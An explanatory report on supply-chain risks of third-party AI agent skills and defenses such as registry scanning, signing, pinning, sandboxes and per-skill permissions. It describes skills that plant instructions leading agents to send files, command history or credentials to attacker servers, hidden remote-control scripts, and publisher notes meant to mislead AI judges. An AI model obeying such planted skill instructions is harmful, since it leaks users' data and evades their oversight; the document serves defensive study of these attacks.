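# The supply-chain risks of reusing third-party agent skills

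## What an agent skill is and whose instructions it carries

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads when a task calls for it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands and send data over a network. Skills give an agent a procedure it would otherwise have to work out each time, such as how to fill in a PDF form or lay out a company's reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, and dozens of other agent products now support it. Users can write their own skills, but more often they install ones that strangers wrote and published, and the agent usually follows their instructions with the user's own permissions.

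### The format

Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the company's documentation for developers, uses a harmless PDF skill as its running example. The folder holds a main file called SKILL.md, a guide to filling in forms (FORMS.md), a technical reference (REFERENCE.md) and a small program, fill_form.py, in a subfolder for scripts. A condensed version of the main file would look like this:

```
---
name: pdf-processing
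description: Extract text from PDFs and fill in forms.
  Use when the user mentions a PDF.
---
# PDF processing
To get the text out of a PDF, use the pdfplumber library.
If the task involves a form, read FORMS.md first.
```

The part between the dashes is the header. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public definition of the format, requires the header to have only a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. An author may add a license, a note on system requirements, a list of pre-approved tools, and a "metadata" field for anything else. The header has no field for a signature or for where the skill came from. An author can type a name and a version number into the metadata, but nothing in the format ties that name to a real person. Simon Willison, a software developer who reviewed the specification when Anthropic opened it to other companies, liked how short it is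 but called it "heavily under-specified" (Willison, 2025).

Below the header, the author can write whatever seems useful. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, a 2026 study of 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files, found a median body of 169 lines, or 687 words. A careful person could read that in a few minutes, though any scripts and reference files would take longer. Estimates of how many skills include code differ. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found executable code in 44.3% of skills on ClawHub, the public registry for skills written for the open-source agent OpenClaw. About two months later, *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found separate code files in only 10% of the registry's skills. The most likely explanation is that the studies defined code differently, since a SKILL.md can contain commands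 without any separate script.

### From installation to execution

Installing a skill can be as simple as copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. The next steps happen in a fixed order, which the documentation describes for the PDF example.

1. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) each, into its system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's first message.
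2. The user asks for something, say the text of a PDF and a summary of it.
3. The agent compares the request with the descriptions, decides that the PDF skill fits, and opens SKILL.md with an ordinary shell command. Only now do the full instructions enter its context window, the text the model is working from.
4. The task involves no form, so the agent leaves FORMS.md unopened.
5. The agent follows the instructions, running commands or bundled scripts as it goes.

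Two details of this sequence matter for safety. First, the user never has to name the skill. The model picks it by matching text against text, and no compiler or type checker verifies the choice (Destefanis, Graziotin et al., 2026, *GitSkills*). Second, when the agent runs a script, only the output enters the context window. Anthropic presents this as a way to save tokens, but it also means that an agent can run a program it has never read. A model's ability to recognize dangerous code helps here only if the agent opens the file first.

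What the agent can do at the last step depends on where it runs. Skills used through Anthropic's programming interface run in a sealed container with no network access. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. The same text can therefore be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, a point *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) makes about skills generally. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing a skill typically gives it the user's full local privileges, with little scrutiny or confirmation. Those privileges cover the user's files, saved passwords and access keys, as well as the shell, a command line that can reach almost everything else on the machine.

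### Why this is a supply chain

A software supply chain is everything that goes into a program before it reaches the user, together with the people and services that provide it. An attacker who gets into the chain can reach everyone downstream without breaking into their machines one at a time. For a skill, the chain includes the author, the repository that holds the folder, the registry that lists it, and whatever the skill calls on. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, model this last part as a graph of dependencies among skills, software packages and online services.

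This supply chain is unusual because it carries instructions. Before skills, an agent took instructions mainly from its user, the company that built it and whoever deployed it. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) observes that skills add an outside party whose text the agent is also supposed to obey.

Skills change the older problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The standard case is a sentence hidden in an email or a web page that the agent has to summarize. Many defenses separate instructions from data by marking the email as data or training the model to ignore any commands inside it. But all of a skill is instructions, so a defense would have to tell the bad ones from the good ones. That can be hard even for a person, as when a skill for making slides asks the agent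 to back up each file to "our central server".

Harm can come through a skill's bundled code or through its instructions. Liu and colleagues show a real case of harmful code in a skill named math-calculator. Its main file, SKILL.md, described only plain arithmetic, but its script gave an outsider remote control of the machine. A larger campaign came to light in November 2026. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings by the firm AIR Security, describes copies of popular skills that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The copies kept the features of the originals, so users had little reason to suspect them. By November 26 the researchers had linked 487 repositories to the campaign, 413 of them surviving copies of the malicious skills and 20 belonging to legitimate developers whose repositories the attackers had broken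 into.

A skill can cause harm through its instructions alone, without malware. The agent carries out instructions it is able to follow, using tools the user has already given it. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, argue that a skill's risk often lies in these instructions, since most of a skill is prose.

A malicious skill is one whose author meant it to do harm. Liu and colleagues count a skill as malicious only if it does something like stealing credentials or hiding functions from the user, and its construction points to deliberate abuse rather than a bug. A vulnerable skill has a weakness its author did not intend. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* examines one example, a skill that prints a password or access key as part of its normal output. That might be merely untidy in an ordinary program,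 but a skill's output goes into the agent's context. Statistics that count risky patterns include skills by careless authors as well as malicious ones.

### Skills, packages and remote tools

A skill most closely resembles a software package, a bundle of code that programmers download and build into their own programs. Liu and colleagues see a key difference in that skills run with privileges the user has granted in advance, so an attacker has no defenses left to break through. This contrast is easy to overstate, because many packages run code during installation with the user's permissions, and attackers have long exploited this.

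Other differences between packages and skills hold up better. A programmer decides to call a package's functions, whereas an agent decides at run time to load a skill. Packages also normally come with a manifest, a machine-readable list of the other packages they need. Skills have no standard way to declare this, so Jia and colleagues had to piece dependencies together from headers, prose and scripts. A package without harmful code is, for most purposes, harmless, but a skill without harmful code may still contain dangerous written instructions.

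A skill also differs from a tool on a remote server. Agents commonly reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of sending a request to an outside program and getting an answer back. The tool's code runs on a machine that someone else administers and has no direct access to the user's files beyond what the agent sends it, whereas a skill's scripts run on the user's side. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds that a developer can check a tool's declared inputs and outputs before using it, but can verify a skill only in part. Remote tools are not necessarily safe, however, because MCP servers describe their tools in ordinary language, which an agent may also take as instructions. Some MCP servers also run locally.

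### Launch, adoption and growth

Anthropic launched skills on October 16, 2025, with an engineering article, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), whose security section warned that malicious skills could lead Claude to leak data. On December 18 the company published the format as an open standard, so that authors could write a skill once and expect it to work in rival products. By April 2026 the standard's own list of compatible products, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase*, had 33 entries, including OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI.

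Registries grew with it. Some, like ClawHub, host skills that authors submit. Others, such as SkillsMP (also known as Skills Marketplace) and skills.rest, mainly index files that already sit in public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. A listing on an index of that kind may mean only that the file exists. For skills.sh, a third large marketplace, *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) drew on a public dump of 133,149 skills from 8,808 publishers. The other main counts are these:

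| Place | Date | Skills | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsMP | late December 2025 | 35,530 | the site's own counter | Skills Marketplace |
| SkillsMP | January 2026 | 73,193 | skills a crawler found | Liu and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | June 6, 2026 | 1,640,440 | listings, of which 1,434,046 were available to download | Jia and colleagues |
| ClawHub | March 2026 | 48,682 | one full snapshot | *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* |
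| ClawHub | March 20, 2026 | 33,399 | a later reconstruction | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | May 31, 2026 | 67,453 | latest versions with a security verdict | Koc and colleagues |
| ClawHub | July 14, 2026 | 68,096 | public listings | Xiong and Zhang |
| GitHub | July 2026 | 3,797,117 | SKILL.md files, copies included | Destefanis and colleagues |

The two March figures for ClawHub differ by about 15,000. Xiong and Zhang lost part of their March data and rebuilt the total from archived records and listings still visible in June, so their total could easily be missing skills that disappeared before June. The exact day of each count also matters, because ClawHub was growing fastest then. Of the listings visible in June, 63% dated from March and April. By May, new listings had fallen to a fraction of the March peak.

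Counting skills on GitHub is difficult because many are copies. Destefanis and colleagues found that 50.5% of the files they collected were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection, which leaves 1,877,981 distinct texts. By splitting the search into small ranges, they retrieved more than ten times the roughly 349,000 matches that GitHub's own search had estimated. Their total is still a lower bound because it excludes private repositories. Distinct texts are the more useful count for studying how skills are written, but copies matter for supply-chain risk because each one is another place from which someone can install a bad skill, and another place to clean up.

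These numbers don't measure use. On ClawHub, the top 10% of skills received 47% of all downloads, so a skill picked at random from a registry probably has few users.

Earlier marketplaces have had similar problems. A study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, found that vetting was weak and that developers could change what a skill did after Amazon had approved it. Researchers have also found thousands of browser extensions secretly sending out user data. Koc and colleagues conclude that extension marketplaces repeatedly outgrow the systems meant to keep them trustworthy, and that agent skills inherit the problem.

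People who work on the problem mostly favor one of three responses, though few would rely on one alone. The first, close to what Koc and colleagues propose, is for registries to check skills much as they check software packages, with scans, reviews, signatures and a record of each version. The second, which Schmotz and colleagues lean towards, is to limit the agent's powers to what the task and the context justify, on the view that some bad instructions will always get through. The third, advised in Anthropic's documentation, is to use only skills that you wrote yourself or got from a source you trust.

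## The view that skills should be checked like software packages

Programmers have installed strangers' code for decades, mostly through registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and attackers have long used those registries to spread malicious packages. The first response to dangerous skills is to check them the way registries check packages. Its main supporters, the OpenClaw Foundation, NVIDIA and companies that sell package security tools, argue that registries faced the same abuse earlier and learned to contain it. Registries scan uploads, publishers sign their work, users lock installs to a specific version, and moderators remove bad packages quickly.

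Snyk (2026), one of those security companies, drew the comparison after scanning 3,984 skills in February. It found typosquatting, where an attacker picks a name that looks like a popular one, and "setup" instructions that do the job of booby-trapped installation scripts. At the time, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, and nobody reviewed or signed the result. Snyk concluded that skills need the same rigor as npm and PyPI. (It also sells a product for this, which the same article promotes.)

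The best argument for checking skills at the registry is that a registry can see patterns no single user can. Snyk traced more than 40 skills, all following one pattern, to a single account. A user looking at any one of them would have seen a slightly odd skill, while ClawHub could have matched them all and banned the account. Central checking also saves users from repeating the same work, which most probably wouldn't do anyway.

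It is less clear how well these measures worked for packages. Koc and colleagues cite a study of PyPI in which malicious packages stayed available on mirror sites after researchers had discovered them. The history supports a fairly modest claim that checks make abuse harder and end it sooner, but package registries are still dealing with it.

### What happens to a skill on ClawHub

ClawHub has gone further than most registries in building such checks, and has changed its system several times in a year. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the first version, from February. ClawHub computed a hash of each skill, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of it changes, and looked it up in VirusTotal, Google's database of known malware. If the hash was new, VirusTotal analyzed the skill itself. ClawHub then automatically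 approved benign skills, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. The maintainers called this "not a silver bullet", because a well-hidden prompt injection could get through.

They then had an AI agent look for risks specific to agents. According to OpenClaw, this caught real attackers, but it was a closed effort that no registry could sustain alone. The current pipeline, built with NVIDIA and announced at the start of June, has three working stages and a fourth that was only a proposal at launch.

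Several programs **scan** each skill before it appears in the catalog. One searches its text and code for known danger signs, such as commands that delete files. VirusTotal runs the bundled files through about 70 antivirus engines. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to find hidden instructions, excessive powers and mismatches between a skill's description and its behavior. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub had added a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent by September. That scanner cannot read compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill containing them until Tencent releases a fix.

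**Evaluate.** An AI agent called ClawScan reads the scanners' reports along with the skill's provenance, metadata and publisher's moderation history, then judges the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. It mainly checks whether the skill's name, description and requested powers fit its content, so a powerful skill can still pass. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files through a login already open on the computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan judged it clean because the author had disclosed what it did. ClawScan judged another skill malicious because it promoted ways to get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection, even though the person installing it might not be the victim. ClawHub's "malicious" label therefore also covers some tools that a registry just doesn't want to distribute.

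A scanner's findings alone do not determine the verdict. OpenClaw mentions one skill with 173 SkillSpector findings that ClawScan still labeled suspicious rather than malicious. Whether that was good judgment or leniency depends on the skill, but the verdict relies heavily on a language model. That model also reads text the publisher wrote, including an optional note explaining unusual behavior. The note can explain why a weather skill needs network access, but a dishonest author can also use it to try to persuade the model that a harmful skill is safe.

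**Skill card.** ClawHub then generates a skill card, a short record of who published the skill, what it can do, what ClawScan found and where the files came from. A May 25 release added a command for retrieving the card (ClawHub, 2026). OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these facts rather than copying them from the publisher's description. For example, the installer shows a verified link to the source code only when ClawHub's server has traced the skill to an exact commit, a saved state of a repository. A link that the publisher typed in stays in the raw data. The card is therefore good evidence of a skill's origin, but its account of what the skill can do is only as reliable as the scans behind it.

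**Sign.** Koc and colleagues marked this stage "proposed, not yet implemented" in May 2026, and it still seems to be unimplemented. OpenClaw's *Skills*, the installer's manual as of July, treated a missing signature as information only, unless ClawHub changed its policy. The October manual, OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, doesn't mention signatures. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, from November, lists upload gates, automated checks, user reports and moderators as the registry's safeguards, but not signing. ClawHub could be testing signatures privately, but its users have no documented way to check one.

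### What a signature would add

NVIDIA already signs the skills in its own catalog. A publisher signs a skill with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public certificate can check the signature. The signature described in NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* covers every file in the skill's folder, so changing a script invalidates it, as changing SKILL.md would. NVIDIA warns, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." It proves that the skill is the one the key's owner signed, so an attacker can sign malware with their own key and the signature will be valid.

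A signature removes the need to trust everyone between the publisher and the user. On ClawHub, verifying an installed skill depends entirely on a response from ClawHub's server, so someone who broke into the server could change both the skill and the response. With a signature, the user can check the skill without the registry. NVIDIA notes that many registries can identify who uploaded a file, but far fewer let users verify the file itself after download.

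Signing might also have helped the legitimate developers whose repositories attackers broke into in the November 2026 campaign. If those developers had signed their skills with keys stored elsewhere, and users had checked the signatures, the altered versions would have failed the check. But if a key is stored in the same account as the code, an attacker who takes over the account gets the key too.

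What the check catches also depends on its settings. NVIDIA's manual recommends the strict setting, which makes the check fail if anyone has added a file since signing. But the example commands in NVIDIA's announcement turn this setting off and ignore unsigned files, so a user who copied them would not be warned about an extra script in the folder.

### Pinning and lockfiles

Even a safe skill can change after someone installs it. Pinning prevents this by keeping one exact version. On ClawHub, each published version is permanent, so a publisher must release a new version to change a skill. But the installer takes the newest version by default. OpenClaw's *CLI*, the May 2026 manual for ClawHub's command-line tool, describes a pin command that freezes an installed skill and can record the reason. The tool will not update or overwrite a pinned skill until the user unpins it, even with the option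 that normally forces an update.

The pin goes into a lockfile, a list of the installed skills and their versions. Some lockfiles record much more. The one kept by qvr, a tool listed on the Go package index pkg.go.dev, includes the exact commit and its author, a hash of the files and the scan verdict. With qvr, the agent can't see skills that aren't in the lockfile, so a folder that someone copies in by hand has no effect. This may be the most useful version of the idea for a company with many developers, because an automated test can reject a project whose skills don't match its lockfile.

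Pinning a skill doesn't ensure that the frozen version was any good, and a user who pins a vulnerable skill won't get the fix until they unpin it. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* also points out that a skill can fetch text or code from the web when it runs, and whoever controls that address can change the content at any time. The skill's behavior can then change while the pinned files stay the same, and a signature would not catch this either. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub's listings and 21% of its confirmed malicious samples fetch and run outside content this way.

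### How protection differs by source

The protection a user gets depends heavily on where the skill comes from, even within one agent. The table compares five routes, based on the OpenClaw and NVIDIA documentation.

| Source | Version installed | Check before installation | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, ordinary publisher | newest, unless the user names one | full pipeline, and the installer refuses malicious releases | none documented |
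| ClawHub, official publisher | newest, unless the user names one | full pipeline, but the installer skips its own check | none documented |
| skills.sh, through OpenClaw | an exact commit on GitHub | none by ClawHub | none documented |
| GitHub repository, directly | whatever the chosen branch or commit contains | SKILL.md must load correctly | only if the author adds one |
| NVIDIA's catalog on GitHub | current copy of the catalog | SkillSpector, before publication | yes, if the user checks it |

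When a user installs a skill listed on skills.sh, OpenClaw looks up the listing's GitHub commit through ClawHub and downloads that fixed version. It labels the skill "Not scanned by ClawHub", and the label remains after updates. Installing directly from GitHub offers less protection, because the files on a branch such as "main" can change and OpenClaw's update command does not update skills installed this way.

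NVIDIA designed its skills to work in Claude Code and Codex as well, but users have to run a separate program to check the signatures. Nothing in the SKILL.md format makes an agent run that program before loading a skill.

The exemption for official publishers is convenient, but it makes their accounts a better target. An attacker who took over such an account would still face ClawHub's scans, but not the installer's own check. Attackers can also benefit from just looking official. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, reported on skills that used official-looking names on the registry. ClawHub identifies each skill by both publisher and name, which helps only if the user looks at the publisher.

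The installer's treatment of the middle category, suspicious releases, also changed during 2026. In July, OpenClaw required users to review a risky release, and a script could continue only with a flag acknowledging the risk. By October, the installer by default printed ClawHub's audit summary with a link and then continued. Users can still set a stricter policy that makes the installer stop and ask. Without one, if an agent is running the command, nobody may see the warning.

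### Taking a skill back

The registry has a fairly well-developed process for removing skills. A signed-in user can report a skill, and OpenClaw's *HTTP API* describes how a moderator can confirm the report and hide the skill in one step. Hiding a skill can remove it from search and prevent users from installing it.

OpenClaw's documentation describes removing an installed skill as a command the user runs, and it describes no way for ClawHub to delete one remotely. Users can run the verify command on an installed skill to get the registry's stored verdict, but they have to think to do it. In *Security*, OpenClaw promises public disclosure when malicious content reaches users because of a platform failure, but it is unclear whether a skill the scanners missed would count as such a failure.

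Deleting the folder also doesn't undo anything the skill has already done. Snyk advises people who installed suspect skills to replace their passwords and access keys, and to check for changes in the files where an agent keeps its memory between sessions. Copies are another problem, as they were on PyPI, because hiding a listing in one registry doesn't remove copies elsewhere, such as those the November campaign left on GitHub.

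### The objection that the danger is in the prose

Package tools were built to read code, but most of a skill is ordinary language. Supporters of registry checks largely concede this. Snyk says that attacks in natural language evade code-based detection. OpenClaw gives the example of a well-meant skill that directs an agent to a command that wipes a company's live systems if one option is wrong. A virus scanner would not flag this skill because it contains no virus.

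Koc and colleagues go further and argue that trust depends on how a skill's stated purpose, the permissions it requests and the setting it runs in fit together, and is not a property of its code. An email summarizer that sends its summaries to a channel the user chose is doing its job, but sending them to a hidden recipient would be theft. This is a serious problem for the analogy with packages, because a registry can certify a skill's files, but its checks don't cover what else is on a user's machine or what that user wanted.

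The list of risks that ClawScan uses as a guide is similarly mixed. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its rankings of common software flaws, began publishing its Agentic Skills Top 10 in 2026. According to the summary in AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), the entries include malicious skills, supply-chain compromise, poor scanning and "update drift", which a registry can help address. They also include over-privileged skills and weak isolation, which depend largely on the agent and the machine. The list is still new. OWASP (2026) labeled its March page version 1.0, while its June document, *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), is version 0.5.

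Supporters reply that the checks now go beyond package tools and that no single one has to be perfect. SkillSpector, Tencent's scanner and ClawScan all read a skill's instructions, which antivirus engines don't do in any useful sense. Antivirus engines check for known malware, pattern searches for risky code, and language models for instructions that don't match the skill's purpose. Koc and colleagues found that the three original scanners rarely flagged the same skills, and they take this as a reason to use all of them. An attacker then has to get past every layer, and many won't bother or will fail. Some succeed. Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* reports malicious skills on ClawHub that evaded its automated scanners. But stopping low-effort, mass-produced attacks still prevents a lot of harm.

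This reply is partly right, but it assumes that the layers fail independently and that attackers can't test their skills against them in advance. The layers that read prose all rely on language models, and a text written to mislead one model might mislead another. Koc and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they warn that SkillSpector and ClawScan may agree because they work in similar ways. The public ClawScan tool, also listed on pkg.go.dev, has a setting that matches ClawHub's own scanners and judge, so both honest authors and attackers can use it to test their skills before uploading.

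This view also depends on people acting on the results. ClawHub rated 37.8% of its skills suspicious in the May snapshot, and a warning that appears on more than a third of a catalog is easy to ignore. Koc and colleagues cite earlier studies in which software developers routinely dismissed warnings from their tools. A false sense of safety would be worse than ignored warnings, and OpenClaw tells users that passing a check does not replace their own judgment.

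None of the three original scanners fully observes what an agent does once it starts following a skill. Koc and colleagues think that running each skill in a sealed test environment and recording every tool call and data transfer would give the most accurate signal. They recommend this as a resource-intensive addition to the scans, but think it would be hard to do for a whole registry.

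## The view that the agent's powers should be limited

A registry has to judge a skill before anyone uses it, without knowing who will install it or what for. Supporters of the second response expect some harmful skills to pass every check, so they concentrate on what an agent can do once it has loaded one. Schmotz and colleagues set out the argument in detail. (One of them works at Snyk, which also wants registries to scan skills, so the two responses are not rival camps.)

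The argument for limiting the agent's powers starts from the fact that a skill consists entirely of instructions. The usual defenses against prompt injection separate instructions from data, and a skill has no data to separate out. Stricter defenses also fit skills badly. Some train the model to rank instructions by source, so that a user's request outranks a sentence on a web page. Others fix the agent's plan from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything untrusted. But people install a skill so that the agent will take steps they never spelled out, so a defense has to work out which of the skill's instructions are bad.

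### The backup line in the pptx skill

Schmotz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a skill for making PowerPoint files. Most of it is ordinary design advice, such as checking for company branding and matching the colors to the content. But a later line marked "Important" instructs the agent to upload every file it changes to "our central server" as a backup, and in the example that server belongs to an attacker. If the agent follows the instruction, the attacker gets a copy of each presentation, and the user still gets the slides they asked for.

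The researchers then add one of two company policies to the agent's system prompt. One approves backups to the central server and requires one after every change. The other forbids transfers to unapproved destinations and requires the agent to report them to the security officer. Uploading the file is correct under the first policy, and an agent that refuses has failed to do its job, but the same upload is theft under the second. Schmotz and colleagues treat the case with no policy as ambiguous. The agent should probably be careful, but a test that penalized every upload would reward agents for refusing legitimate work.

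The skill's text is the same in all three cases. A scanner that reads only the text has to give both companies the same verdict, so it will be wrong for one of them. A better scanner would have the same problem, because the file doesn't show whether a given company approves of the server.

This argument doesn't cover every attack. Another skill in the same benchmark presents ransomware as a data-protection guideline, and no sensible company's policy would allow it. The benchmark has 30 such obvious attacks and 41 that depend on context, but the researchers chose that mix, so it doesn't show how common each kind is among real malicious skills. A scanner can also be useful without reaching a verdict, for example by reporting that a skill uploads files to a certain address and leaving the decision to the company. But it has to find the instruction first, and attackers can put instructions in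 a skill's images, which worked in 43.1% of the test cases in *MMSkillRisk* (2026).

Whether an agent's action is excessive depends partly on what the user asked for. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a real skill called deep-work, which records work sessions on the user's computer and draws a chart of them. When a user asks for the past week's chart, the skill also has the agent send the report, details of the computer and its command history to an outside Telegram account. Sending a report could be legitimate if the user had asked for it, so Wu and colleagues call an action over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorize it or if the agent could complete the task without it. They found such actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills.

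Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating skills as untrusted by default, giving each one only the powers it needs, and using context to decide whether to allow actions with outside effects. Developers can do this in several ways, which work best together.

### Sandboxes and network allowlists

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program. It doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so if a skill's instructions lead an agent to run a harmful command, the operating system still blocks anything outside the boundary. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The same limits apply to every program the command starts, including a skill's bundled scripts, which an agent may run without reading. The sandbox also blocks changes to the folders that hold Claude Code's settings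 and skills, so a script can't loosen its own limits or rewrite another skill.

A limit set outside the model is especially useful because some commands run before the model can refuse them. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that an author can include commands that Claude Code runs before the model reads the skill, for example to insert a list of recent changes to a project.

A network allowlist is a list of the sites that programs may contact. Claude Code's list starts empty, and sandboxed commands reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that relays their traffic and checks the name of each site. When a command needs a new site, Claude Code normally asks the user. An administrator can instead set one list for the whole company and have the proxy block all other sites. This would handle the pptx case correctly for both companies without anyone reading the skill,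 because only the first company would have the backup server on its list.

The protection depends heavily on settings, which Anthropic describes in its documentation for the sandbox:

| Limit in Claude Code | Default | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | off | an administrator requires it for everyone |
| Writing files | project folder, temporary folder and added folders | the user blocks more locations |
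| Reading files | almost the entire computer | no personal files outside the project |
| Network | asks about each new site | refuses any site not on the list |
| A command that fails in the sandbox | Claude may retry it outside, usually after approval | no retry |
| A sandbox that cannot start | commands run without it | Claude Code exits |

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. On Windows, commands run without the sandbox unless the user runs Claude Code inside a Linux environment. Under the default settings, a sandboxed command can read saved passwords and access keys. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* therefore overstates the protection when it claims that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated".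 Users can isolate what the sandbox doesn't cover by running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

### Permissions for each skill

A sandbox usually applies the same limits to every skill, so one that formats documents has the same access as one that publishes software. In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose giving each skill its own permissions, modeled on those for Android apps. Each skill comes with a manifest listing the capabilities it needs and whether the agent may use each one freely, only after asking, or not at all. SkillGuard checks every tool call against this manifest. Since a shell command can do almost anything, a second AI agent reads the command and any script it launches to work out which capabilities they use.

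In one test, an attacker added a backup step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step ran a script that sent the document to an outside server. The manifest allowed the skill to read files but not to send data out, so SkillGuard blocked the script. Across 50 skills and three agents, SkillGuard cut the success rate of context-dependent attacks from 35.3% to 20.7% and that of obvious attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. The share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, from 87.1% to 80.6%. The entire drop came from Codex, which fell from 97.6% to 78.0%, probably because some manifests left out permissions the tasks needed. Codex also took nearly twice as long because it tended to make a new plan after each refusal.

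SkillGuard is an add-on to Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, so it is not evidence of what they enforce by themselves. Pan and colleagues could run it on all three without modifying them because each lets an outside program check a tool call before it runs. They used small models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger models.

A larger problem is who writes the manifest. In the tests, the researchers wrote each one from the clean version of the skill. On a public registry, the skill's author would normally write it, and an attacker could declare that the skill needs network access. Someone else would then have to review whether the request is reasonable, and registries already struggle to do such reviews.

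Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, automates part of that check with a program called SkillFortify. For each resource, such as files or the network, it estimates whether the skill needs no access, read access, write access or full control. For example, a web address in the text implies at least read access to the network, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. SkillFortify reports a violation if the estimate exceeds what the author declared, so a skill that openly declares excessive access can still pass. Bhardwaj proves that a skill with no violations cannot go beyond its declared capabilities, but the proof covers only the kinds of behavior that the program models. SkillFortify may miss a web address that a skill assembles while running, and enforcement at that stage has been designed but not built. In a test on 540 skills,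 SkillFortify flagged none of the 270 benign ones, and its overall score implies that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones.

### Confirmation prompts and approval fatigue

Asking the user leaves the decision to someone who may know the context, such as an employee who knows whether the company has a central backup server. But people who see many requests, nearly all of them harmless, tend to start approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The studies cited by Koc and colleagues, in which developers dismissed their tools' warnings, suggest that programmers do this too.

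Permissions for each skill could make this worse. When Pan and colleagues examined real skills, they classed 52.8% of the permissions as dangerous, and SkillGuard is designed to ask the user about these. A user can approve a permission for the whole session, which reduces the number of prompts but also means the user considers the request less often.

Tired users also grant lasting permissions. In Claude Code, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a website keeps it approved in later sessions. A rule that always approves a certain download command also lets the command run outside the sandbox without another prompt if it fails inside, though the user probably only meant to stop the interruptions.

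One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. Claude Code has a mode that runs most sandboxed commands without approval, since the sandbox already contains them, and asks mainly about commands that need access beyond it. Another mode has a second model review such requests in place of the user. It can allow access to a website for a single command only. Repeated requests don't bore a model as they might a user, but an attacker can try to mislead it.

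The SkillGuard researchers automatically approved every request for a capability that the manifest declared, which simulated a user who approves prompts without reading them. Successful attacks still fell by about 40% to 50%, entirely because the system refused anything the manifest didn't allow. Firm limits therefore provide some protection even when the user approves every prompt.

### Checking each action against the task

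Current systems can confirm that an agent may call a certain service, but, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains, they generally can't confirm that a particular call serves the user's task. Actions that are acceptable separately may also be harmful in sequence. For example, an agent that reads a confidential file and then sends an email could leak the file. Similarly, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* that skills that were harmless alone could cause harm together. *VIGIL* (2026) addresses this by enforcing rules on the sequence of calls in a run as well as on single calls.

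The easiest kind of check to install is another skill. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes SkillSonar, a guard skill that has the agent compare each proposed action with the user's request and what has happened so far. For riskier actions, the agent must justify the step, narrow it where possible, and, if it affects sensitive data or outside accounts, ask the user. But the same agent reads the malicious skill and applies the guard, so text that misleads it about the task may also mislead it about the check.

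Wu and colleagues make the comparison before the user runs the skill. Their program, SkillScope, maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, generates tasks that a user might request, and replays the skill with a suspicious action removed. If the task still succeeds, the task didn't need the action. SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action happens only when a task needs it. This cut the over-privileged actions that occurred in testing by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task.

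Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RuntimeTickets*, remove language models from the final decision. Before the run, a model reads the task and the skill and proposes a "ticket" of conditions for sending data out:

- The data must go to the recipient named in the task.
- Its content must pass a check for the expected kind of result.
- The total sent must stay within the amount the task requires.

A program accepts a proposed ticket only if it stays within the permissions the agent already has. The program then freezes the ticket, and ordinary code checks each transfer. A malicious skill might influence the proposed ticket, but it can't gain any power the agent didn't already have.

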